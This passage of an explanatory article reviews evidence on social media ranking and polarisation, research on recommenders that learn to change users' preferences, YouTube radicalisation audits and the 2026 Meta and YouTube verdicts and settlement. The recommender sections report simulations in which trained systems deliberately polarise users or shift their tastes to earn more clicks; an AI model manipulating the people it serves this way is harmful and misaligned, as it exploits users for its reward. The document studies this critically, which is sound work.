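Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts can affect how people feel about the other party, but did not test whether X's ranking shows people more of them. In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This fits poorly with the simplest account of engagement ranking, in which posts rank highly because they make people angry. However, Milli and colleagues found more hostility in Twitter's ranked feed than in its chronological one, so the ranking may favour hostile posts for reasons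 that counts of likes and reposts don't capture.

The effect on feelings also appears in a longer experiment. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. They analysed data from 9,386 people, including a control group that kept the platforms' own rankings. One alternative moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and moved down insults and moral outrage. Another added stories from 95 credible news organisations with a range of political views. Of the other three, one promoted constructive posts without demoting outrage, one promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one promoted posts that challenged stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.

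On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side. An index that also measured how comfortable people would be with friends from the other party improved by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. Only the ranking that demoted outrage and the one that added news had statistically significant effects individually. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news.

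With the changes, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If the X result holds up, X could reduce hostility a little without people spending less time there, and its ranking would be a poor choice even for a business that cared only about time on the site.

But participants reported slightly worse experiences with the alternatives, by 0.038 standard deviations on average. The biggest declines came from adding news and from challenging stereotypes, perhaps because the news was gloomy and people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. The ranking that added news reduced hostility but made people's experience worse. The reverse happened in Milli and colleagues' simulation, where people got more of what they wanted but attacks on their opponents remained. A feed that serves its users well may still fail the wider standard that Jha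 and colleagues call social judiciousness.

This experiment's main weakness is that many people dropped out. More than 17,000 installed the browser tool, but the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the dropout biased the comparison. Their tool could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the experiment probably understates the effect the same rankings would have if people saw them on phones too.

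### Why the results differ

| Study | Change to the feed | People | Length of change | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | About 40,000 | 3 months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking switched on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts on X moved down or added | 1,256 | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more |
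| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

Of these four studies, the two that found an effect on affective polarisation promoted or demoted particular kinds of posts. The two that found none replaced one whole feed with another, which changes many things at once. On Facebook, the chronological feed contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content, so its effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen and left most of the feed alone. Their experiment is better evidence than the chronological comparisons about the effect of hostile posts, but weaker evidence about the rankings that companies actually used. Other narrow changes, in the 2020 experiments that removed reshared posts or political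 adverts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, produced no detectable change in polarisation, perhaps because none of these experiments selected posts for their hostility.

The length of the experiments alone does not explain the pattern, since effects appeared after seven days and over six months but not after three months on Facebook. The choice of outcome measure probably matters more. People's feelings about the parties may be hard to change in a few weeks, while their views on a new criminal investigation may be less settled. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about party loyalty and affective polarisation, they would have concluded that X's ranking had no political effect.

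A ranked feed can still influence people after they leave it, because they still follow the accounts they found through it. People who leave the platform lose those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Those people also gave up everything else on Facebook, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ranking contributed.

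The month in which an experiment runs may affect its result. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation of a chronological feed that showed users only leading accounts they had retweeted the month before. The feed reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of months. The simulation did not measure political attitudes, but it gives a reason to be cautious about any experiment run during a single election campaign.

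### Effects beyond one person's feed

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small number of people. Suppose a thousand volunteers in a large city stop seeing the post about cyclists. Its author loses perhaps a few dozen comments, does not notice and writes a similar post the next day. If the platform changed the ranking for the whole city, the author would lose most of the audience and might start posting about the footbridge instead. The experiment can measure how reading the post affects the volunteers, but not how the ranking affects what people write.

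Narayanan's objection to companies' A/B tests also applies here, since both groups live in the same society. If engagement ranking has led politicians to insult their opponents, volunteers with chronological feeds still hear the insults on television and from friends. But the groups would also look alike if ranking had no effect on politicians, so a null finding is not evidence of hidden harm either.

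Ranking still influenced what the volunteers saw in their chronological feeds. In the 2020 experiment, their friends still had ranked feeds and chose what to share from them. Milli and colleagues point out that over time a ranking also influences which accounts people follow and what authors learn to write. If Twitter's ranking had already made ordinary tweets angrier, Milli and colleagues' comparison with a chronological feed would understate the ranking's effect.

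Stray and colleagues expect that a platform would reduce polarisation more if it changed the ranking for everyone, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more constructively. That is possible, but a compassion score would also be a proxy, and people could learn to write spiteful posts that a language model scores as compassionate. Researchers using a browser tool cannot test which would happen, because only the platform can change the incentives for everyone who posts.

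## YouTube and the claim that recommenders change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a recommender rewarded for clicks will get more of them if it learns to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than if it only looks for items people already like. He says that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the system would get more clicks by making people more extreme, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. zdgroff (2021) quotes the passage in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, which accepts the argument in principle but doubts that current systems do this.

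If Russell is right, feeds have a problem that a better proxy would not solve, because a system that changes what people want can score well on any measure of whether they got it, including an honest survey. By contrast, a better proxy would have improved Facebook's 2018 formula, which counted insults as friendly contact. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), an article about Russell's ideas, presents YouTube's pursuit of viewing time as the most alarming example of misaligned AI.

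### How changing someone can pay

Suppose someone clicks on half of the bicycle repair videos that a recommender shows them, but on only 30% of its videos about a supposed plot to ban bicycles. After being shown ten of the plot videos, they become absorbed in the subject and start clicking on 80%. A system that maximises the chance of the next click will stick to repair videos, while one that maximises clicks over 100 showings will choose the plot videos, because they get about 75 clicks and the repair videos get about 50.

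| Showings | Short-sighted: clicks | Far-sighted: clicks |
|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Next 90 | 45 | 72 |
| Total | 50 | 75 |

The far-sighted system loses two clicks at the start and gains 27 later. This produces a net gain if the system counts clicks over at least 17 showings, including the first ten.

Engineers often set a system's foresight with a discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of a reward for each step of delay. If the showings continue indefinitely, the two plans are worth:

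repairs = 0.5 ÷ (1 − d)

plot = (0.3 + 0.5 × d¹⁰) ÷ (1 − d)

The plot videos win when the discount factor d is above about 0.91, because d¹⁰ is then greater than 0.4. When d is 0, only the next click counts, so the repairs always win.

The plan also works only if tastes can change. If the person's tastes stayed the same, the ten showings would be wasted and the system would end up with 48 clicks. But not everyone's tastes have to change. If the system goes back to repair videos for everyone who stays uninterested, the plan still increases clicks on average as long as more than about 7% of people change.

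The same arithmetic applies to subjects other than conspiracy theories. It would also favour showing ten opera videos to someone who would come to love opera, so one still has to judge whether a particular change is bad for the person.

### Incentives that training can hide

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a general version of the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data a system receives, caused by the system's own behaviour. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by ending up with more predictable users. Its users can become more predictable as a group without anyone changing their mind. For example, if inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away from a news site, the remaining readers may be easier to predict.

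An incentive of this kind can exist without a system learning to act on it. Training that counts only short-term rewards tends to hide the incentive, because the benefit arrives too late. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this protection is with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns the program an extra half point immediately but lowers its score in the next round by a full point. A program trained to maximise only its current-round score should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did.

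The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many programs in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs learned to cooperate, investing in the future even though each was still trained on the present round alone. Even without an outer loop, programs trained with Q-learning, a common method, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

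Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article came back less often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only in systems more than 60% accurate. Because the researchers had built the shifts into the simulation, their finding is that a change in the training method can make them larger. To prevent this, they proposed rotating programs between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own investment. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

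Companies also have a kind of outer loop, since engineers launch the versions that do well in A/B tests and drop the rest. A long enough test could favour a version that makes its users more predictable, even if the underlying model predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues note that the problem can arise in any system trained on human feedback, which would include chatbots trained on users' ratings.

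### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The paper calls user tampering "learnable" if a system can influence a user's interests and can expect more reward from doing so. A system "exploits" user tampering when it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make, under the same training, if recommendations had no effect on users' later tastes.

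They trained a system to recommend 30 political articles to each of five simulated users, choosing each time from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever partisans saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%.

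The system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying a left-wing user's politics. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although few left-wing users clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which these users now clicked on more than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they already liked. It used the same strategy on kinds of partisans that were absent from its training.

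A crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out tampering. They acknowledge that the simulation is far simpler than a real platform. They based the polarisation rule on research showing that people who see a lot of content from the other side can become more partisan, but chose the strength of the effect themselves.

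Existing remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, are hard to apply here. On a media platform, the system changes the person who clicks, while the rule that a click earns a point stays the same. Designers could instead reward the system for recommending what a fixed model of the user would have liked, but a user who became interested in politics independently of the system would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

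### Penalising changes in taste

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to check a recommender before launch. A company would train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to infer how their tastes change and to simulate how the same users would respond to the new recommender. It would judge the items the simulated users choose by both the tastes they started with and the tastes they would have developed if recommendations had been random. A recommender would score badly if it shifted users' tastes towards videos they would have disliked at the start.

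Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users. Some of the tastes these users could have were easier to predict than others. The table gives the total scores when the recommenders trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Judged by current tastes | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
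| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The short-sighted recommender also changed people's tastes, though less. Adding a penalty for straying from the two baselines solved most of the problem but reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight. But Facebook weakened its model of what was bad for the world because people opened the app less often, so it seems very unlikely that a platform would give up 30%.

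Neither baseline accurately describes what people should want. Someone who learns Spanish from videos no longer matches either, and Carroll and colleagues accept that their method would flag some harmless changes. They also designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would benefit from manipulating its users, and wrote that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

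### Whether YouTube meets the conditions

After YouTube switched from clicks to watch time in 2012, its recommender could still be short-sighted, because a system can predict watch time for one video at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper, says that most practical recommenders estimated immediate engagement and ignored long-term effects on behaviour. It proposes reinforcement learning as an improvement. In the paper's simulation, users' interests changed with what they watched, and Jain and colleagues let the system see those interests so that they could focus on how it learned to influence them. They also studied the quality of what people watched, so the influence need not have been harmful, but they regarded influencing users' interests as something a recommender could usefully learn.

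Google had already tried reinforcement learning on real users. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues describe a system they tested in live experiments on YouTube and presented at a conference in February 2019. The system condenses a user's watch history into a list of numbers and gives each of millions of videos a probability of being recommended. Training raises the probability of videos that led to more reward. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this system did not run the whole recommender, and its main measure of success was the time people spent watching.

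Chen and colleagues added up rewards over four to ten hours, so the system could be rewarded for a change in taste that took hold within an evening, but not for one that increased rewards only months later.

The system also had to learn from records of what earlier versions had recommended, which made long plans harder to discover. To correct for differences between versions, training gives more weight to recorded choices that the new version would make more often than the old one did. For a sequence of choices, these weights multiply. If the new version were twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the sequence would get 1,024 times the weight, and a few unusual viewers could dominate the training. YouTube used a simpler correction that deals with one choice at a time. According to the survey, this correction is biased, and it would give the system only a rough idea of what a coordinated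 run of ten videos might achieve.

In June 2019 the New York Times reported that Minmin Chen, who led the research, had told an audience that the system could lead users towards a different state instead of recommending what was familiar. YouTube replied that it had adopted reinforcement learning to make recommendations more accurate and reduce a bias towards popular videos. Both descriptions could be true, since discovering a new hobby also changes a viewer's state.

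Meanwhile, YouTube was trying to measure more than watch time. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, reported that the company had introduced two new internal metrics in two years but was still deciding how to define quality. In AI Podcast's *YouTube Algorithm Basics*, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, describes people who watch videos and later wish they had gone to bed or read a book. YouTube surveys viewers and feeds their answers into its machine learning system. This should help reduce recommendations of videos that people regret watching, but someone who has become absorbed in a conspiracy theory may give videos about it five stars.

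YouTube has since rebuilt parts of its system with language models. *PLUM* (2025) describes one for finding candidate videos. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a YouTube speaker explains how the company adapted Google's Gemini model for recommendations, using information such as the last hundred videos a person watched. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a YouTube paper about using AI agents to improve the company's models, says that developers increasingly treat recommendation as a reinforcement learning problem, aiming to maximise "cumulative utility over time". If those agents keep whichever changes do best over several weeks, they could act as the sort of outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

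AIR Media-Tech's *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* (2026), a guide for video creators, reports, citing YouTube's help pages, that recommendations use watch history, dislikes and satisfaction surveys. YouTube has not published the weights it gives these signals or how many hours or days of later results its current models count. It has used some training that counts later results, but outsiders can't tell whether that training covers a long enough period to reward a lasting change in someone's tastes.

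### Testing the rabbit hole

Researchers have mostly tested a simpler idea, that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to more extreme videos. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. They sorted political channels into three groups, from critics of political correctness to white nationalists. Many people who commented on the most extreme channels had previously commented on the milder ones. The researchers also collected over two million recommendations in 2019. They could easily get from the mildest group to the middle one by following recommended videos, but reached the most extreme group only through recommended channels.

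The comments are good evidence that some people moved towards extreme channels over several years, but they don't show why. Someone might have found an extreme channel through a recommendation, a friend's link or a guest who had also appeared on a channel they already watched. The recommendations that Ribeiro and colleagues collected were also not personalised, so real viewers may never have seen them.

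For their 2023 study, *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Annie Chen and colleagues recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. About 6% watched at least one video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for roughly 80% of the time spent on such channels. These viewers tended to have already expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels already or arrived through links on other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for such channels.

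Other researchers use automated accounts, which let them control what the recommender knows about a viewer. UC Davis' *‘The Backdrop’ Podcast Features Scholar on How Social Media Algorithms Can Foster Political Radicalization* describes how Muhammad Haroon's team had such accounts watch left- or right-leaning videos every day and checked whether their homepages became more biased. The university presents the work as evidence that algorithms can play a role in radicalisation. Haroon and colleagues' 2023 audit of YouTube, which used 100,000 automated accounts, had more mixed results. Recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept watching. A growing share came from channels that the researchers considered problematic, such as conspiracy channels. That share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

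An automated account that follows every recommendation may behave quite unlike a person. To address this, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the viewing histories of nearly 88,000 real users in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024). One bot replayed everything a person had watched, while others started with the same videos and then chose only from YouTube's recommendations, according to fixed rules. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the people did, and the difference was greatest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer to adjust.

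This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommender was pushing typical viewers towards partisan videos at the time. It is much weaker evidence about Russell's claim, because a bot has no tastes to change. The researchers treated real users' tastes as the alternative to the algorithm, but years of recommendations may have partly shaped those tastes.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues tested how recommendations affect people's political opinions. They built a site that resembled YouTube and altered YouTube's own recommendations to make them more slanted or more balanced. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, even heavy-handed changes had little effect on opinions about policy. The exposure was brief, so the experiments cannot rule out a change that builds up over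 a year, and Liu and colleagues warn that academic studies may be too small to detect modest effects. But a recommender that optimises for only the next few hours would benefit from changing users' tastes only if they changed within those hours, and political opinions changed little in that time.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) reports that the project found YouTube's recommendations disproportionately responsible for these videos. People who volunteer to report regrets are hardly typical viewers, and their reports suggest that the system misjudged their tastes, since they would presumably have enjoyed the videos if it had successfully changed those tastes.

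### YouTube before 2019

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning those that come close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. That December it said that the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%. Outsiders cannot check this figure. If it is roughly right, an audit of viewing in 2020 would have come after this drop and could not show how much people watched before it.

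All the studies of viewers, bots and experimental sites described above used recommendations from after the announcement. Ribeiro and colleagues also collected recommendations after it, although the comments in their dataset go back much further. Researchers can't rerun the recommender of 2016, and YouTube has not released the records of what it recommended to whom.

The older system could also have affected the results of later audits. Some of the subscribers Annie Chen and colleagues observed in 2020 might have discovered extremist channels through recommendations in 2017, but by 2020 they would have looked like people who had sought out those channels themselves. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar lasting effect on X. Nobody has shown that this happened on a large scale with extremist YouTube channels, but it could have, so low exposure among non-subscribers after 2019 does not show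 that the earlier recommender was harmless.

YouTube's change reduced the spread of one kind of video. A filter like this does not remove the underlying incentive, since a system that optimises for long-term engagement could still increase it by cultivating any taste the filter does not cover.

### The missing evidence from deployed systems

One reply to zdgroff offers a simpler explanation for extreme recommendations. People click on extreme political videos, so a system that maximises clicks recommends more of them, and watching them makes people more extreme. The system would behave the same way even if its users' opinions never changed. In Lerman's similar account, training favours whatever provokes quick emotional reactions. Either process could do great harm without any system having learned to change people.

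The two explanations make different predictions about the first ten videos in the bicycle example. A short-sighted system would not choose a video with a 30% chance of a click over one with a 50% chance, except as an occasional experiment to learn about a user's tastes. A far-sighted system would, if it had learned that the 30% video leads to more clicks later. The same forum user, reallyeli, suggested testing for this by giving an algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and a less attractive one that polarises the people who click on it. To run such a test on YouTube, researchers would need the system's estimates of immediate and future reward, which none of the auditors had.

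No public study has found a deployed recommender making this sacrifice to change its users. The X experiment supports part of the theory, because switching on the ranking changed some people's opinions and the accounts they followed, but it did not test whether X gained anything from those changes. Russell's argument is sound as a warning about what far-sighted training can reward, but his claim that social media algorithms already behave this way goes beyond the evidence.

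The size of the effect matters a great deal. In the bicycle example, ten videos raise the click rate from 50% to 80%. If they raised it only to 51%, the plan would need more than 210 showings to produce a net gain in clicks, and the system would have to detect a one-point change among everything else that happened to the viewer in the meantime. zdgroff suspected that such gains would be too small to distinguish from noise. YouTube could find out by applying the method of Carroll and colleagues to its own records, which are far more extensive than any academic team could collect.

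## Instagram, YouTube and teenagers: the 2026 verdicts and settlement

Academic auditors have had to study recommenders from the outside, but courts can demand a company's records. In 2026, American jurors saw internal documents from Meta and Google and heard Meta's executives testify about teenagers' safety and mental health. Two juries found against the companies in March, and in August Meta agreed to pay most American states up to about $17 billion. Engagement ranking was one of several features the plaintiffs blamed, and American law gave them good reasons to concentrate on the other features.

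### Two verdicts in two days

On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe Instagram and Facebook were. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, reports that the jury counted 75,000 violations. The maximum penalty of $5,000 for each brought the total to $375 million. *Juries in California, New Mexico Rule Against Meta*, an article in a Christian advocacy group's publication, Daily Citizen, reports that some of the evidence came from investigators who posed as children. They found that the platforms showed them sexually explicit material unprompted and let adult predators contact them. Recommendations may have supplied some of that material, but the verdict concerned what Meta told the public. In August the court also ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, and limited under-18s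 to 90 hours of use a month.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury reached its verdict in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M. and her lawyers call Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said that addiction to social media had made her mental health problems worse. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). It found by ten votes to two on every question that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had failed to warn of dangers, according to Good Morning America. The jury held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. Kaley won $6 million, half of it in punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Daily Journal's *Punitive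 damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* (2026).

Meta argued that Kaley's troubles came from a turbulent home life, and that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. According to its data, she had watched Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos, for about a minute a day on average. That figure is limited evidence of how much she used YouTube, because it leaves out everything else she watched on the site, and Shorts launched only in 2020, when she was already a teenager.

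On 9 June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Meta's design features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta appealed, and YouTube did the same in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

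In the next Los Angeles test case, the plaintiff, a Florida minor known as R.K.C., settled with Google, TikTok and Snap but dropped his claims against Meta without payment, days before jury selection. Meta said he had averaged less than ten minutes a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Daily Journal's *Florida minor drops Meta claims days before bellwether trial*. Thousands of similar cases remain.

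### Suing over the design

To avoid Section 230, the law that defeated the Rohingya refugees' lawsuit, Kaley's lawyers blamed the companies' product design rather than users' posts. A company is negligent in its design if it fails to take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. In a related claim, defective design, the plaintiff alleges that the product itself is unreasonably dangerous. Neither claim requires the plaintiff to show that a particular post was harmful.

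The lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos and notifications that bring people back to the apps. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* adds recommendation systems to the list. The recommender was part of the case, but the jury's answers do not show how much it contributed. The questions covered negligence and failure to warn, and a juror could have answered yes because of the notifications alone.

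Ranking is also the hardest feature to separate from content. If a girl picks up her phone because of a notification, keeps scrolling because the feed has no end, and watches a diet video because it plays automatically, her lawyers can criticise all three features without mentioning diets. To argue that the ranking should have chosen a different video, they have to talk about the video. Kuhl's jurors were told to ignore the content of what Kaley saw, so they could consider whether the system was meant to keep her watching, but could hardly consider whether it picked things that were bad for her.

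Courts have disagreed about which design claims can proceed. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, ruled that Section 230 barred claims over algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but she allowed claims over weak parental controls and filters that alter people's appearance. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta. PPC Land reports that in August another federal judge held that personalised feeds for minors were not protected speech. That ruling weakens a separate defence based on the First Amendment.

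Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the distinction between design and content is false. He argues that nobody would become addicted to an endless Instagram feed if every video showed paint drying, so the harm must come from the content. He also fears that small sites, unlike Meta, could not afford to defend themselves against such lawsuits.

The paint example shows that design alone can't hook anyone, but design may still increase the time people spend on content they like. The same funny videos might occupy a child for twenty minutes on a page that ends and two hours on one that scrolls endlessly. Masnick's objection is much stronger against ranking, because ranking consists entirely of choosing content.

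### The August settlement

The states' case against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August. Four states, including California, accused the company of designing features that drove compulsive use and of misleading the public about the risks. They and others also alleged that it had collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. The first witness, former Meta engineering director Arturo Béjar, testified that the company judged its products by how often and how long people used them, even at the expense of users' well-being (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

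Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg could testify, and admitted no wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* confirms that Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day, although some early reports call it "proposed". It took effect the next day.

News reports give different totals for the settlement because they include different payments. Meta's ten instalments to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories could reach $16.7 billion. Another $459 million settles complaints about Facebook data shared with outside companies, which brings the total to the $17.1 billion New Jersey announced. Legal costs of $75 million raise it to $17.2 billion. Texas has a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, which explains the figure of about $18 billion in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) and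 in Meta's own announcement. New Mexico had already won its case, and Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Only about $12.2 billion of the multistate money is guaranteed. The other $5 billion depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar restrictions and comparable payments. The guaranteed part averages $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's revenue in 2025.

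Most of the product changes concern when and how long teenagers use the apps. The table gives the main rules for users under 18, many of which a parent can relax.

| Feature | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, not counting messages or videos of at least 22 minutes |
| Night use | No access to feeds from midnight to 6am |
| Notifications | Off from 10pm to 7am, and mostly muted during school hours |
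| Pauses | Interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and a notice after 15 minutes without a break |
| Like counts | Hidden by default |
| Filters | No effects that imitate cosmetic surgery |
| Autoplay | An option to turn it off, which parents can enforce |
| Ranking | An option to make a chronological feed of followed accounts the default |

If the three rivals adopt equivalent rules, the daily limit falls to one hour per app and the night block runs from 10pm to 7am. Otherwise, the time limits last five years and most other obligations last ten.

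Endless scrolling remains, and so does the personalised feed, unless a teenager or parent chooses the alternative. Meta must offer teenagers the chronological feed every 90 days, without favouring either answer, unless they turn the reminders off. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain, who directs the campaign group Tech Justice Law, objects that the deal relies on parents instead of addressing default algorithms designed to keep children on the platforms. Béjar compared the daily limit to a two-hour ration of cigarettes, because it doesn't change what the feed delivers. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that the agreement lets Meta define harm.

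One clause comes closer to regulating the ranking, by requiring Meta to keep measures that interrupt repeated exposure to certain subjects, such as dieting, muscular bodies and personal accounts of mental distress. A moderator checking these posts one at a time would find nothing wrong with most of them, because any harm comes from seeing many in a row. Only a system that chooses the sequence can prevent that. But Meta says it already has such measures on Instagram, so the clause mainly stops it from removing them there.

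Nobody can yet judge the results. The pauses and the chronological option are due in late December 2026, and most other changes by late February 2027. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data, but the public will see only summaries, and the first will come more than a year after the settlement.

### What Meta's own researchers found

The settlement is poor evidence that Instagram harms teenagers, and Meta's internal research is more informative. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought such a sum very unlikely, but a company facing even a small fraction of it might settle a case it expected to win.

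According to slides that Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that girls struggling with any of eleven other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more often said Instagram helped than hurt. Both findings rely on girls' own judgement of what caused their feelings, which may be wrong.

Béjar helped design a later survey that asked about recent experiences instead. In 2021, about one in eight Instagram users under 16 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. This is good evidence that bad experiences were common, but it does not show how many of those contacts began with a recommendation or how they affected anyone's mental health.

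In 2020 Meta also ran an experiment with the survey company Nielsen, called Project Mercury, in which some people stopped using Facebook for a week. These participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings unsealed in November 2025. Meta ended the project, and its staff attributed the result to negative media coverage, which might have led people to expect to feel better. But one employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone later said the company had ended the study because its method was flawed.

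The objection about expectations is reasonable, since participants know they have quit Facebook. But it applies to every deactivation experiment, and a company that wanted to know the answer could have tried a better design. The filings give only the direction of the effects, not their size, and the participants were general Facebook users rather than teenagers on Instagram.

The internal study most relevant to the recommender came later. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Meta had surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and examined what Instagram showed them. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using the app, 10.5% of what they saw was related to eating disorders, for example by displaying or judging body shapes. For the others, the figure was 3.3%. Meta's researchers could not establish the direction of causation. Teenagers who already felt bad might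 have spent longer looking at such posts, and a ranking system that learns from viewing time would then have shown them more. In that case, the ranking would still have increased their exposure, but the extra posts might or might not have made them feel worse.

Meta had also tested one of the changes it later agreed to make. In a project called Daisy, Instagram hid like counts from some users because teenagers had said the numbers made them anxious. Staff wrote that they saw no change in overall measures of well-being. Hiding like counts, which the states presented as an important protection, may therefore do little on its own, though a permanent change for nearly every American teenager could have a different effect from a short test.

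### Experiments and surveys outside Meta

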